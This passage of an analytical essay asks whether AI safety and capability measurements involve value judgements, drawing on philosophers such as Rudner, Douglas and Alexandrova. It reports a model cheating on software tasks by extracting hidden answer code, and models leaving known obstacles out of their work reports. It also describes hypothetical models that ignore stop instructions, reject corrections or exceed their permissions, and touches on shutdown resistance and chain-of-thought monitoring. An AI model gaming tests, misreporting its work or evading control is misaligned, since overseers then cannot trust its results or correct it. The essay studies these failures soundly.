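where *p* is the probability that the agent's run has a particular length, and the sum covers all possible lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that ends up with each half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the longer run scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness. In these grids, then, removing one motive for resisting shutdown cost almost nothing. It is a promising result, but a grid is so much simpler than an office or a chemical plant that it says little about the price there.

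### The monitorability tax

Oversight is another part of controllability, and researchers have measured part of its downside on much more capable models. Many models write a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a task. The monitor is usually another model that reads the chain of thought.

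OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much computing in its initial training as the smallest. It varied how long each model reasoned, then compared how easy the models were to monitor when they were equally capable in mathematics, science and coding. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A developer could therefore get the same capability with better oversight by using a smaller model that reasons for longer and paying for the extra computing when people use it. OpenAI calls this cost the monitorability tax.

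OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer that has already decided to pay for the extra computing could instead let the larger model reason for longer, which would make it somewhat more capable than the smaller one. OpenAI describes the size of this loss in words, as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability". It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation in training. It also did not count the extra time that users would spend waiting.

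OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though this varies widely between kinds of work. A company can spend this without making its model less accurate, but the money and processors are then unavailable for anything else. OpenAI also wrote that related security work had caused great cost and delay to its research.

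### How a better method can end a dispute

Better methods can sometimes make an argument about exchange rates unnecessary. Xie and colleagues' results for s1.1-7B are an example. They trained the model on DirectRefusal and two other safety datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, using first the original examples and then the rewritten ones. The middle column again gives the share of harmful answers to BeaverTails questions, by that benchmark's standard of harm.

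| Training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 55.1% | 48.8% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 17.1% | 95.6% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 40.0% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 4.8% | 97.2% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 39.9% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 1.9% | 91.2% |

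Suppose two developers care only about reasoning accuracy and harmful answers. One would give up 1 point of accuracy to remove one percentage point of harmful answers, and the other would give up 2. With only the original datasets available, the first should choose STAR-1 and the second DirectRefusal, and they could argue at length about which rate was right.

With the rewritten version of DirectRefusal, both developers want the same model, though neither has changed their priorities. It is more accurate than the original STAR-1 and gives fewer harmful answers, so the first developer should switch however they weigh safety against accuracy. Compared with the original DirectRefusal, it gives 7 more harmful answers per 1,000 but is 30.2 points more accurate. The second developer would refuse to switch only if they valued avoiding each additional percentage point of harmful answers at more than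 43 points of accuracy.

Deciding first how much to give up for safety would have been wasted effort here, though nobody could have known in advance that rewriting the examples would work so well.

The developers must choose again if they also care about jailbreaks. The rewritten DirectRefusal gives safe answers to 91.2% of them and the rewritten STAR-1 to 97.2%. To gain those 6 points, the developers would have to give up 4.6 points of accuracy and accept 29 more harmful answers per 1,000 BeaverTails questions. The new methods have moved the frontier, but it still contains more than one option. The difference in accuracy is now much smaller than the 22 points that originally separated the first two developers.

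OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) makes a similar claim about a leading model, GPT-6 Astra. It reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. If so, a buyer who cares only about those two things has no reason to choose Sol. But the document also reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than Sol's, so a buyer who depends on reading a model's chain of thought still has to weigh that loss against the two improvements.

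Making a model more capable can also reopen a choice that seemed settled. The Qwen model from which s1.1-32B was trained averaged 40.76% on Huang and colleagues' three accuracy tests and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the BeaverTails questions. Training it to reason raised its average accuracy to 63.40% and its rate of harmful answers to 60.4%. A developer who was happy with the original model would then have had to decide how much of the new ability to give up to reduce the harmful answers.

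## Whether safety measurements already contain value judgements

The safety tax experiments compared how many harmful answers a model gave before and after training. To count those answers, someone had to decide which were harmful, or choose another model to decide. If that decision depends on moral or political values, those values already affect the figures people use to choose between capability and safety.

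### The example of well-being

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls such findings mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical claim, usually about causes or correlations, with at least one term whose definition depends on a value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers must decide what it means for a life to go well before they can compare the well-being of commuters with that of other people.

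Psychologists define well-being in three main ways. Some equate it with happiness, a surplus of pleasant emotions over unpleasant ones. Others use life satisfaction, which is a person's own verdict on her life as a whole. Still others use flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Each definition rules out some findings in advance. A life-satisfaction questionnaire can't show that someone is doing well if he complains about everything, and a tormented artist who is living exactly the life she wants will score badly on a measure of emotions.

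The choice of definition can change a practical conclusion. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether or not newer data support this finding, a government that believed it would conclude that making people richer promotes well-being if that means life evaluation, but does little for it if that means emotional well-being. The government could not settle which definition to use by collecting more data on income and mood.

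In a mixed claim, the value judgement is part of the finding. Alexandrova distinguishes this from the way values influence what scientists choose to study. For example, someone may investigate commuting because she cares about commuters, and still record only travel times and distances.

### Does "harmless" work the same way?

Dung argues that claims about AI alignment mix fact and value, because calling a system aligned involves judging that its behaviour is desirable. In a hypothetical experiment, a developer tests a chatbot on 100 requests for dangerous information and 100 questions from people with worrying symptoms, then trains it for safety and repeats the test.

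| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives dangerous information | 30 | 5 |
| Refuses a medical question | 5 | 40 |

The chatbot's scores in mathematics and coding stay the same, so the developer announces that the training made it safer without any loss. This is true if harm means only giving out dangerous information, because harmful responses fell from 30 to 5. But if leaving a sick person without help also counts as harm, harmful responses rose from 35 to 45 and the announcement is false. People who disagree about which definition to use can still agree about what the chatbot did in every case.

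Dung's main real example is the 2022 paper by Bai, Jones and colleagues, who let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful and harmless. They reported that developers could combine alignment with training in special skills "without any degradation in alignment or performance". Dung imagines a reader who thinks users often underrate the helpfulness of long, careful answers because they take time and concentration to read. Training a model to please raters might then make it less helpful while raising its helpfulness score. This reader could accept every rating in the paper and still conclude that models are harder to align than the results suggest.

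Dung concludes that alignment research is strongly value-laden, meaning that values play a larger part in it than in many other sciences. Mixed claims are central to the field. Its results also affect decisions such as which systems companies release, and its methods are new enough that mistakes are likely. He doesn't extend this conclusion to all machine learning research. Claims about how accurately a program recognises images are not usually mixed, and studies of the inner workings of very simple models may have little effect on public decisions.

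### Three ways to score controllability

Testers have to make similar choices about controllability. So far, the comparison of versions A and B has used only the number of stop instructions that each ignores. A tester could also count how often a model rejects a correction and returns to its old approach, or how often it goes beyond the permissions its operator gave it, for instance by opening an account it had no authority to use. Suppose the failures per 1,000 opportunities are as follows:

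| Failure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores a stop instruction | 20 | 5 |
| Rejects a correction | 10 | 12 |
| Exceeds its permissions | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 34 | 35 |

B is more controllable if the tester looks only at stop instructions, but A is more controllable if she looks only at corrections or only at permissions. A developer could get figures like these by training B heavily to obey stop instructions and neglecting everything else.

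If the tester counts every failure equally, A does slightly better. A also solves more tasks, so there is no trade-off. But if she thinks exceeding permissions is only half as bad as the other failures, the totals become 32 for A and 26 for B. B then does better on failures while A still solves more tasks, so the developer has to choose between them. Whether the developer has to give up any capability for controllability can therefore depend on a weight that did not come from the tests.

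Part of that weight is empirical. If operators rarely tell the model to stop but often give it passwords, permission failures will be more common in practice than in the table. Investigators can also find out what usually happens after each kind of failure. They would still need a value judgement to compare a leaked password with a crushed finger. The tester can avoid making that judgement herself by reporting the three counts separately and leaving readers to weigh them.

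The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two latest models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Someone who averaged all the tests might see hardly any difference, but a manager who relies on those reports to decide when to intervene could reasonably consider the new models less controllable.

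### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Capability scores depend on scoring decisions too. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Writing for METR (2026) in January, a lead author on the original research warned against confusing this with how long a model can work independently.

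Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
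- Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

A hypothetical example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure (METR's standard rule), 67% if the tester discards the cheating attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon under the standard rule and within it under the other two. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

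The scoring rule affects how Sol ranks against its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Sol's figure of more than 270 hours would far exceed the figure of at least 16 hours that The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives for Mythos. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to both models, though, and METR considers none of its three figures for Sol robust. METR instead relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

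The best rule for counting cheating seems to depend mostly on what the number is for, although the choice looks like a value judgement, partly because "cheating" is a word of blame. A company deciding how much programming to hand over to Sol should count cheating as failure, because its own projects won't have a hidden answer for Sol to copy. A security agency might be more interested in the exploits themselves, as evidence that the model can break into systems. Even the agency should be wary of the 270-hour figure, since copying the answer to a long task doesn't show that a model could have done the work.

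Someone who wants to know what Sol can do without cheating might discard the attempts in which it cheated. That is reasonable only if Sol would have done about as well honestly on those tasks as it did on the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts makes it look more capable than it is. Testers could check by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

People's moral views make little difference to this. Someone who admires Sol's ingenuity and someone who is appalled by it can agree that a company can learn nothing from copied answers about how much work to delegate. Values do affect whether METR sets out to help companies or security agencies, but even defenders of the value-free ideal accept that values influence which questions researchers study. METR's three results show that a capability score depends on its purpose, but not that it contains a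 moral judgement.

One way to tell the difference is to fix the purpose and see whether people with different values still disagree about the score. Suppose everyone agrees that the chatbot test is meant to show parents whether the chatbot is harmless. Some will still say that refusing to help a sick teenager is a harm, while others will call it a sensible precaution. A combined controllability score has the same problem, because people can agree that it is for chemical plants and still disagree about how to weigh an injury against a leak of confidential data. With a count of ignored stop instructions, as with the time horizon, people who agree on the purpose are much less likely to disagree about the score.

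### Peters's reply

One possible reply is that the purpose of the chatbot test was too vague. On this view, if parents ask how often the chatbot gives out dangerous information, nobody needs to discuss what harm is. The philosopher Uwe Peters (2020) makes a similar reply to Alexandrova in *Values in science*. He argues that once researchers define a term and keep the definition explicit, their results are relative to that definition, and are true or false whether or not anyone shares the values behind it.

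This amounts to making conditional claims, as Betz recommends. If the developer and a doctor who is more worried about refusals each state what they count as harmful, their totals are compatible, and anyone can check both against the same transcripts.

Peters thinks the value judgement lies in the choice of definition, which we can reasonably regard as a step before the science starts. He compares it to choosing a research topic, since a psychologist who defines well-being as life satisfaction has in effect decided to study life satisfaction. He admits that other people may count defining terms as part of science, but points out that they too rely on a value judgement about what deserves to be called science.

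Alexandrova had already considered conditional claims of this kind and doubted that they would keep values out of research. Scientists would still have to decide which definitions of well-being to use. They can't just follow ordinary usage, because people in the same community disagree. They can't use every definition either, since philosophical and religious traditions supply far too many, including knowledge of God. They could leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials, but she thought this would waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

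Peters has reasonable answers. Scientists could use the definition that most people hold, or report how many people hold each one. They could choose a definition because nobody has studied it yet, which is a purely scientific reason. If scientists know more about which definition is best, whoever chooses should listen to them. A tester who has read thousands of transcripts probably knows better than a minister which failures matter, but she can share that knowledge with the minister.

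His reply seems right that a safety test can use a word like "harmless" without becoming a matter of opinion, provided its findings are carefully worded. People who want evidence to come first can go on using such tests. But they have to say what they are measuring, and someone has to choose what that is.

### What explicit definitions leave open

Researchers often don't say what they are measuring, and Peters agrees that this is a problem. Dung accepts Peters's point in principle, so his own conclusion is about current practice. It would be much weaker if alignment researchers stated their ethical assumptions.

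For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, drawn from work that cites four influential papers, including the one by Bai, Jones and colleagues. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described values and that 82% used preferences instead, typically by asking a person or another model which of two responses was better. In 91% of the papers, they found no mention of whose values the model was supposed to follow. In one exception, a team at OpenAI wrote that it had aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its own labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

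The 79% figure is approximate. Pairs of readers agreed about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values, but by a standard measure this was only about a fifth of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. A paper can define "harmful" precisely without discussing values in general, so the survey doesn't show how many safety scores rest on undefined terms.

Even with a careful definition, testers will meet cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a tester decides that a model has ignored a stop instruction if it is still running after five seconds. One model pauses with the message "This will leave the valve open. Stop anyway?" and is still waiting for an answer when the five seconds are up. The tester has to choose between penalising a model that may have prevented an accident and rewarding it for not doing as it was told. The tester can write a new rule and rescore the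 results, so Peters's reply still holds. But Alexandrova expects scientists to face this sort of decision throughout a study, and it will probably fall to whoever is scoring the transcripts.

With human raters, researchers don't need a rule that covers every case, but the finding is then about what the raters thought. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. It is a fact that the staff thought this, but concluding that the models can't yet design useful evaluations also requires assuming that the staff are good judges of usefulness. That is easy to accept because designing evaluations is their job. It is harder to accept that hired raters are good judges of harm in general.

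Officials also usually want to know whether a model is safe in the ordinary sense, and a precisely defined count answers that question only if it captures what they care about. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science*, which builds on Alexandrova's work, suggests that value considerations can directly help support the ethical side of a mixed claim. In the invented experiment, the doctor might persuade a minister that abandoning sick people is a serious harm. The minister would then have good reason to stop believing that the training made the chatbot safer, though he had seen no new data. Peters could rightly say that the minister had merely switched definitions, but if the minister was about to approve the chatbot because it was "safer", the switch matters as much as a new test result would.

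Nobody needs to choose a definition when a result holds on all the definitions in dispute, and Alexandrova recommends checking whether it does. If the training had also reduced refusals from 5 to 4, it would have made the chatbot safer on both definitions of harm. OpenAI makes this kind of claim about GPT-6 Astra, saying that it handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

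Where the result does depend on the definition, Alexandrova would consult the people affected as well as the experts. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture of well-being. The final version included happiness and life satisfaction alongside life expectancy and education. The office dealt with much of the disagreement by including as many items as it practically could. A similar consultation might persuade testers to report on corrections and permissions as well as stop instructions. But if these results were combined into a single controllability score, whether version A or version B ranked higher would still depend on how much weight each failure received.

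## Whether accepting a safety claim takes a value judgement

Suppose a tester and her critics agree that a model is safe if it would ignore fewer than 10 stop instructions per 1,000 in the long run. They have already made any value judgement that definition contains. The tester gives a model 1,000 stop instructions and it ignores 5. She can't be certain it is safe, because an unsafe model with a long-run rate of 10 per 1,000 would ignore 5 or fewer about 7% of the time. She has to decide whether the result is good enough to call the model safe, and some philosophers think she can't do that without considering how bad a mistake would be.

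### Rudner's argument

The best-known version of this view comes from the American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner thought other people had defended it badly. They had pointed out that scientists choose what to study and that they have biases, which defenders of value-free science could admit without giving up their ideal. Rudner's own argument concerns the moment when a scientist draws a conclusion:

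1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." In AI safety, the mistake can be a false clearance (judging an unsafe system safe) or a false alarm (judging a safe system unsafe).

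Rudner argued that people should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He asked why they hadn't insisted on being surer, and whether they had consciously considered the matter at all. His argument doesn't depend on the answers, because he was describing what good scientific reasoning must include, whether or not scientists notice themselves doing it.

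Hardly anyone disputes that evidence is incomplete. Rudner's critics have mostly questioned whether scientists need to accept hypotheses at all, and whether moral consequences should determine when they accept one.

### The costs of error and the decision to release

When the decision is whether to release a model, the costs of error imply a definite limit. Let *D* be the loss from withholding a safe system, such as the work that customers can't get done. Let *H* be the loss from releasing an unsafe one, and let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe. Releasing it then has an expected loss of *p* × *H*, and withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Releasing is better when

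*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Someone who thinks a false clearance would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm has *H* = 99*D*, so she should release the system only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 1%. Someone who thinks it would be 9 times as bad should release it at anything below 10%. Suppose both accept that the probability is 4%. Their expected losses are:

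| | If *H* = 9*D* | If *H* = 99*D* |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.36*D* | 3.96*D* |
| Withhold | 0.96*D* | 0.96*D* |

The first column favours release and the second favours withholding, though the two people agree about the test results. At 4%, they only need to know whether *H* is more or less than 24 times *D*. As with the exchange rate between capability and controllability, they don't need to agree on an exact figure.

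The formula assumes that a system is either safe or unsafe, that the only options are to release it or withhold it, and that people should minimise their expected loss. A developer could often do something in between, such as releasing the model only to offices, but adding options wouldn't remove *D* and *H* from the calculation. Rudner is right that whoever decides on release needs a view about how bad each mistake would be, though it is less clear that this person has to be a scientist.

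### Reporting the probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should instead work out how probable each one is on the available evidence. An evaluator who followed him would report the 4% without calling the model safe or unsafe.

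His best reason is that one hypothesis can serve many purposes. "This vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. It might be for children or for pet monkeys, and evidence good enough for the monkeys might not be good enough for the children. A scientist who had to accept or reject the hypothesis once and for all would not know how much harm an error would do. Evaluators are in the same position when they don't know whether a model will format spreadsheets or run a chemical plant. MacGillivray later made the same point about flood estimates, which do more or less harm when wrong depending on who uses them.

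Jeffrey wasn't fully satisfied with his proposal. One difficulty is that an evaluator may have no good basis for saying 4% instead of 1% or 15%. He noted that the most influential statisticians of his day thought that in many cases nobody could justify any figure. One of them, Abraham Wald, proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. In the simplest version of the release decision, the worst result of releasing is *H* and the worst result of withholding is *D*, so anyone following the rule would withhold the model whenever *H* is larger. Both people in the example would withhold it, however remote the danger. Jeffrey called this a counsel of extreme pessimism. A decision-maker without a probability therefore has to judge how pessimistic to be, as well as how bad each mistake is. Betz's conditional claims, which let a scientist report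 less than a probability, would help her describe the evidence honestly, but the decision-maker would still have to make that judgement.

In 1953, Rudner had already replied to proposals like Jeffrey's. A scientist who determines that the probability is 4%, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4%. She must have judged the evidence for that figure strong enough, which again takes a value judgement.

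This isn't convincing as a point of logic. People can be fairly confident that it will rain without accepting any statement about exactly how confident they are. An evaluator can also be unsure of her own figure without settling it. If she thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, she can use the average, which is still 4%, for a single decision about release. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that uncertainty about uncertainty doesn't go on forever, because in a well-run study ordinary statistical methods put fairly precise bounds on the error due to chance.

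But Rudner makes a good practical point in his reply. To arrive at 4%, the evaluator had to take many other things as settled. She assumed that the software recorded every stop instruction, that the test tasks resembled real work and that the 5 failures she counted were all real failures. She could in principle attach a probability to each assumption, but no evaluator has time to do that for all of them.

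### Levi on accepting and acting

Unlike Jeffrey, the philosopher Isaac Levi agreed in 1960 that scientists accept hypotheses, but he denied that the practical consequences of error should determine when they do. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, explain that Levi found an unstated premise in Rudner's argument, that choosing to accept a hypothesis as true amounts to choosing to act on it in pursuit of some goal. Without that premise, the moral consequences of acting wrongly have no obvious bearing on what a scientist should accept. Levi thought science had its own aims, such as finding out what is true, and that these aims should set its standards of evidence.

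People can accept a claim without acting on it, or the reverse. Engineers use Newton's mechanics although they know it is false, because it is accurate enough for their work and easier to use than the theories that replaced it. In an emergency, a government may act on a hypothesis that has only weak evidence, but no scientist comes to believe the hypothesis because of that. Someone can also believe that a model is safe and still refuse to connect it to a chemical plant, since she may not be sure enough to risk other people's lives. Whether high stakes can also affect what she ought to believe is a separate question.

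Levi's reply works well for ordinary research. A team studying why models ignore stop instructions might conclude that long tasks are the cause. Nobody releases a model because of this finding, so the team can use its field's normal standard of evidence, and other researchers can build on the finding or overturn it.

Safety verdicts are often different because people attach consequences to them. If a company's rules allow release as soon as an evaluator declares a model safe, her declaration effectively releases it. If-then protocols deliberately link findings to responses in advance. Rudner's unstated premise is false as a general claim about belief, but a rule can make it true of a particular verdict.

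Even then, someone other than the evaluator can make the value judgement. The people who write the rule could allow her to declare a model safe only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 1%. But if the rule only requires the model to be "safe", she has to decide for herself how sure to be.

### Three tumour counts from the same slides

Jeffrey and Levi both asked what scientists should do after they have gathered the evidence. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that scientists run inductive risks much earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her main example is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer.

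In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had given rats dioxin for two years and then examined their organs. Regulators relied heavily on the slides of the female rats' livers. Pathologists evaluated these slides at least three times. The first results appeared in the original study. Robert Squire produced the second set in 1980 for the EPA. A panel of seven pathologists produced the third in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. Each time, they counted how many rats had liver tumours:

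| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Nobody had repeated the experiment. The pathologists disagreed about which abnormalities were tumours. The 1990 panel used a new classification system meant to be clearer, but still had to settle its disagreements by majority vote. After the panel's lower counts came out, Maine relaxed its limits on dioxin.

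Douglas asks what a pathologist should do with a borderline slide from a dioxin study. If she calls all such slides healthy, she will probably miss some tumours, and the public may be exposed to more dioxin than is safe. If she calls them all cancerous, she will probably count some tumours that aren't there, and industry may pay for needless regulation. Douglas concludes that the pathologist has to consider which mistake would be worse, because scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable results of their errors. Officials can't take over that responsibility when they never hear about the choices.

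Douglas gives values only an indirect role. A pathologist may consider the harm of missing a tumour when she decides how much evidence she needs before calling a slide cancerous, but she should not call a slide healthy because she would like dioxin to be harmless. Douglas thinks scientists can leave moral values out where there is almost no chance of error, or where an error would affect nobody outside the field.

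The same risks arise when scientists interpret the counts. None of the three evaluations found a significant increase in tumours at the lowest dose. Dioxin may be harmless below a certain level, or 50 rats may be too few to reveal a small effect, since a study of that size can't detect a 1% increase in cancer. Countries that assumed that such a harmless level exists allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

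Douglas shows convincingly that a figure like 4% can depend on earlier choices that the reader never sees. How much those choices matter depends on what the reader wants to know. All three evaluations found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses, so an official who only wanted to know whether large amounts of dioxin give rats cancer could have used any of them. An official who wanted to know how many rats developed tumours at the middle dose would have got 54% from one evaluation and 18% from another.

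It is harder to accept that the pathologist should let the consequences affect her count. She could list borderline slides separately and publish the totals with and without them. She could also estimate how likely each one is to show a tumour. If there are 20 borderline slides, each with a 40% chance, the best estimate is that 8 show tumours. Counting none of them would probably make the total about 8 too low, and counting all 20 would probably make it about 12 too high. Like the doubled count for version A, the higher total would add her caution to the regulator's own.

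But as with Dung's objection about too many conditions, scientists make far too many choices to report each one like this. Even if they report the most important ones, whoever handles the data will still make some judgements. *Inductive risk* (Dressel 2022) concludes that inductive risk is a powerful criticism of the ideal of value-free science but doesn't completely refute it.

### Fitting uncertainty into a form

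Even an evaluator who has tracked her uncertainty carefully has to report it to somebody. Suppose she thinks the probability that a model is unsafe is somewhere between 2% and 12%, and can't narrow it down, but the government's form has only two boxes, "below 5%" and "5% or more". Ticking the first may contribute to a false clearance, and ticking the second may contribute to a false alarm. Her evidence isn't enough to determine which box is right, so she will probably consider which mistake would be worse.

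In 2012 the philosopher Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She accepts that critics had found faults in his argument and repairs it by looking more generally at the form in which scientists must communicate their results. She also relies on the difference between private and public decisions. If the evaluator were deciding only whether to use the model herself, she could act on everything she knows, including her doubts, whereas a minister has to act on what the evaluator reports.

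This argument applies whenever an adviser's uncertainty is more complicated than the form lets her report, which must be very often. How much it matters depends on the form. If the government adds a space for a range, the evaluator can write "2% to 12%" and the problem mostly disappears. If the instructions say to tick the higher box whenever the range covers both, the people who designed the form have made the judgement for her. Steele gives good reason to think advisers can't avoid value judgements altogether, but governments can make those judgements smaller by asking better questions.

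### Do values make a standard less arbitrary?

People who agree with Rudner often argue that a standard of evidence is arbitrary unless moral or social values support it. Many scientists treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook that said nothing was sacred about such levels. Perhaps values can explain why the figure should be 5% instead of 4% or 6%, if science alone can't.

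Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that values can't justify an exact cut-off either. They imagine researchers with feminist values who are testing whether a drug causes breast cancer. These researchers relax the cut-off from 5% to 9% because they consider it especially bad to miss a danger to women. But their values don't justify counting a result of 8.99% and not one of 9.01%. The new cut-off is as arbitrary as the old one, and it lets through more false positives. In their view, the line between enough evidence and too little is vague, like the line between a few grains of sand and a heap, and people can use a vague distinction sensibly without a reason for its exact position.

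They are right that values don't produce a sharp line in research. A decision about release is different, because the formula turns values into a limit. If *H* is 99 times *D*, the limit is 1%, and anyone who chose 10% would be making a mistake by her own values. The limit is only as precise as the comparison between *H* and *D*. A person who thinks *H* is between 50 and 150 times *D* gets a limit between about 0.7% and 2%, which is vague but still clearly rules out releasing a model at 4%. Uygun Tunç and Tunç would probably not object, since they distinguish the standard for treating something as evidence from the standard for acting on it, and allow social values to affect the second.

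They also object that if values can change a standard of evidence, something has to limit how much. Otherwise, people could lower the standard until they could accept whatever they hoped was true, or raise it until no evidence of danger could meet it. They cite psychologists who showed that researchers with lax enough standards could find evidence that listening to a Beatles song made people younger. But if the limit comes from science, they argue, then science determines the standard after all. This is a serious objection to letting each researcher adjust her own standard. It has less force against the release formula, which keeps the chance of danger separate from *H*. A company that badly wants to release its model can argue for a low *H*, in public and against opposition, but a low *H* doesn't reduce the chance of danger from 40% to 4%.

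Uygun Tunç and Tunç think scientists can balance the two kinds of error on scientific grounds alone, by weighing new discoveries against accuracy. For a safety test, it is hard to see what that balance would be. The most neutral-looking rule is to minimise the total number of mistakes, but this treats a false clearance and a false alarm as equally bad. Setting *H* = *D* in the formula gives a limit of 50%, so the developer would release any model that was more likely to be safe than not. Hardly anyone would want that rule for a model that runs dangerous machinery.

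Values can't set the standard by themselves either. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Nonepistemic Values* (2019) asks how far scientists should adjust their standards if values are relevant, and for AI safety the answer also depends on how common unsafe models are. Suppose a test clears 90% of safe models and wrongly clears 5% of unsafe ones. If 100 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, it clears 810 safe models and 5 unsafe ones, so about 0.6% of the cleared models are unsafe. If 800 of every 1,000 are unsafe, it clears 180 safe models and 40 unsafe ones, so the figure is about 18%. The person with a 1% limit and the person with a 10% limit would both release a cleared model in the first case and withhold it in the second. Uygun Tunç and Tunç make a related point about physicists, who demand much stronger statistical evidence than psychologists do. They attribute this to differences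 such as sample size and how often hypotheses in each field turn out to be true, and see no sign of different moral values.

Their best practical argument is that scientists need shared standards to compare and combine results. If one laboratory demands strong evidence before it reports a danger and another demands very little, nobody can tell from their reports whose model is more dangerous. In a later version of the paper, *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), they describe value-freedom as an ideal for a whole scientific community, which controls its errors over the long run, and argue that the reliability of the procedure behind a conclusion justifies it. This ideal is attractive for evaluators, but less so when a model is about to be released.

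### When an evaluator can't tell whether a model failed

Suppose a developer will release a new model only if it ignores no more than 10 of 1,000 stop instructions in a test. The evaluator finds 8 clear failures. In 6 other cases, the model wrote to a file at about the moment the instruction arrived, and the log doesn't show which came first. In each of these cases, the model either ignored the instruction or didn't, but the evaluator doesn't know which. This differs from the example of the model that stopped to ask about an open valve, where testers knew what had happened and had to decide what to call it.

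| How she treats the 6 unclear cases | Failures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All as passes | 8 | Release |
| Each as 30% likely to be a failure | 9.8 | Release |
| Each as 50% likely to be a failure | 11 | Withhold |
| All as failures | 14 | Withhold |

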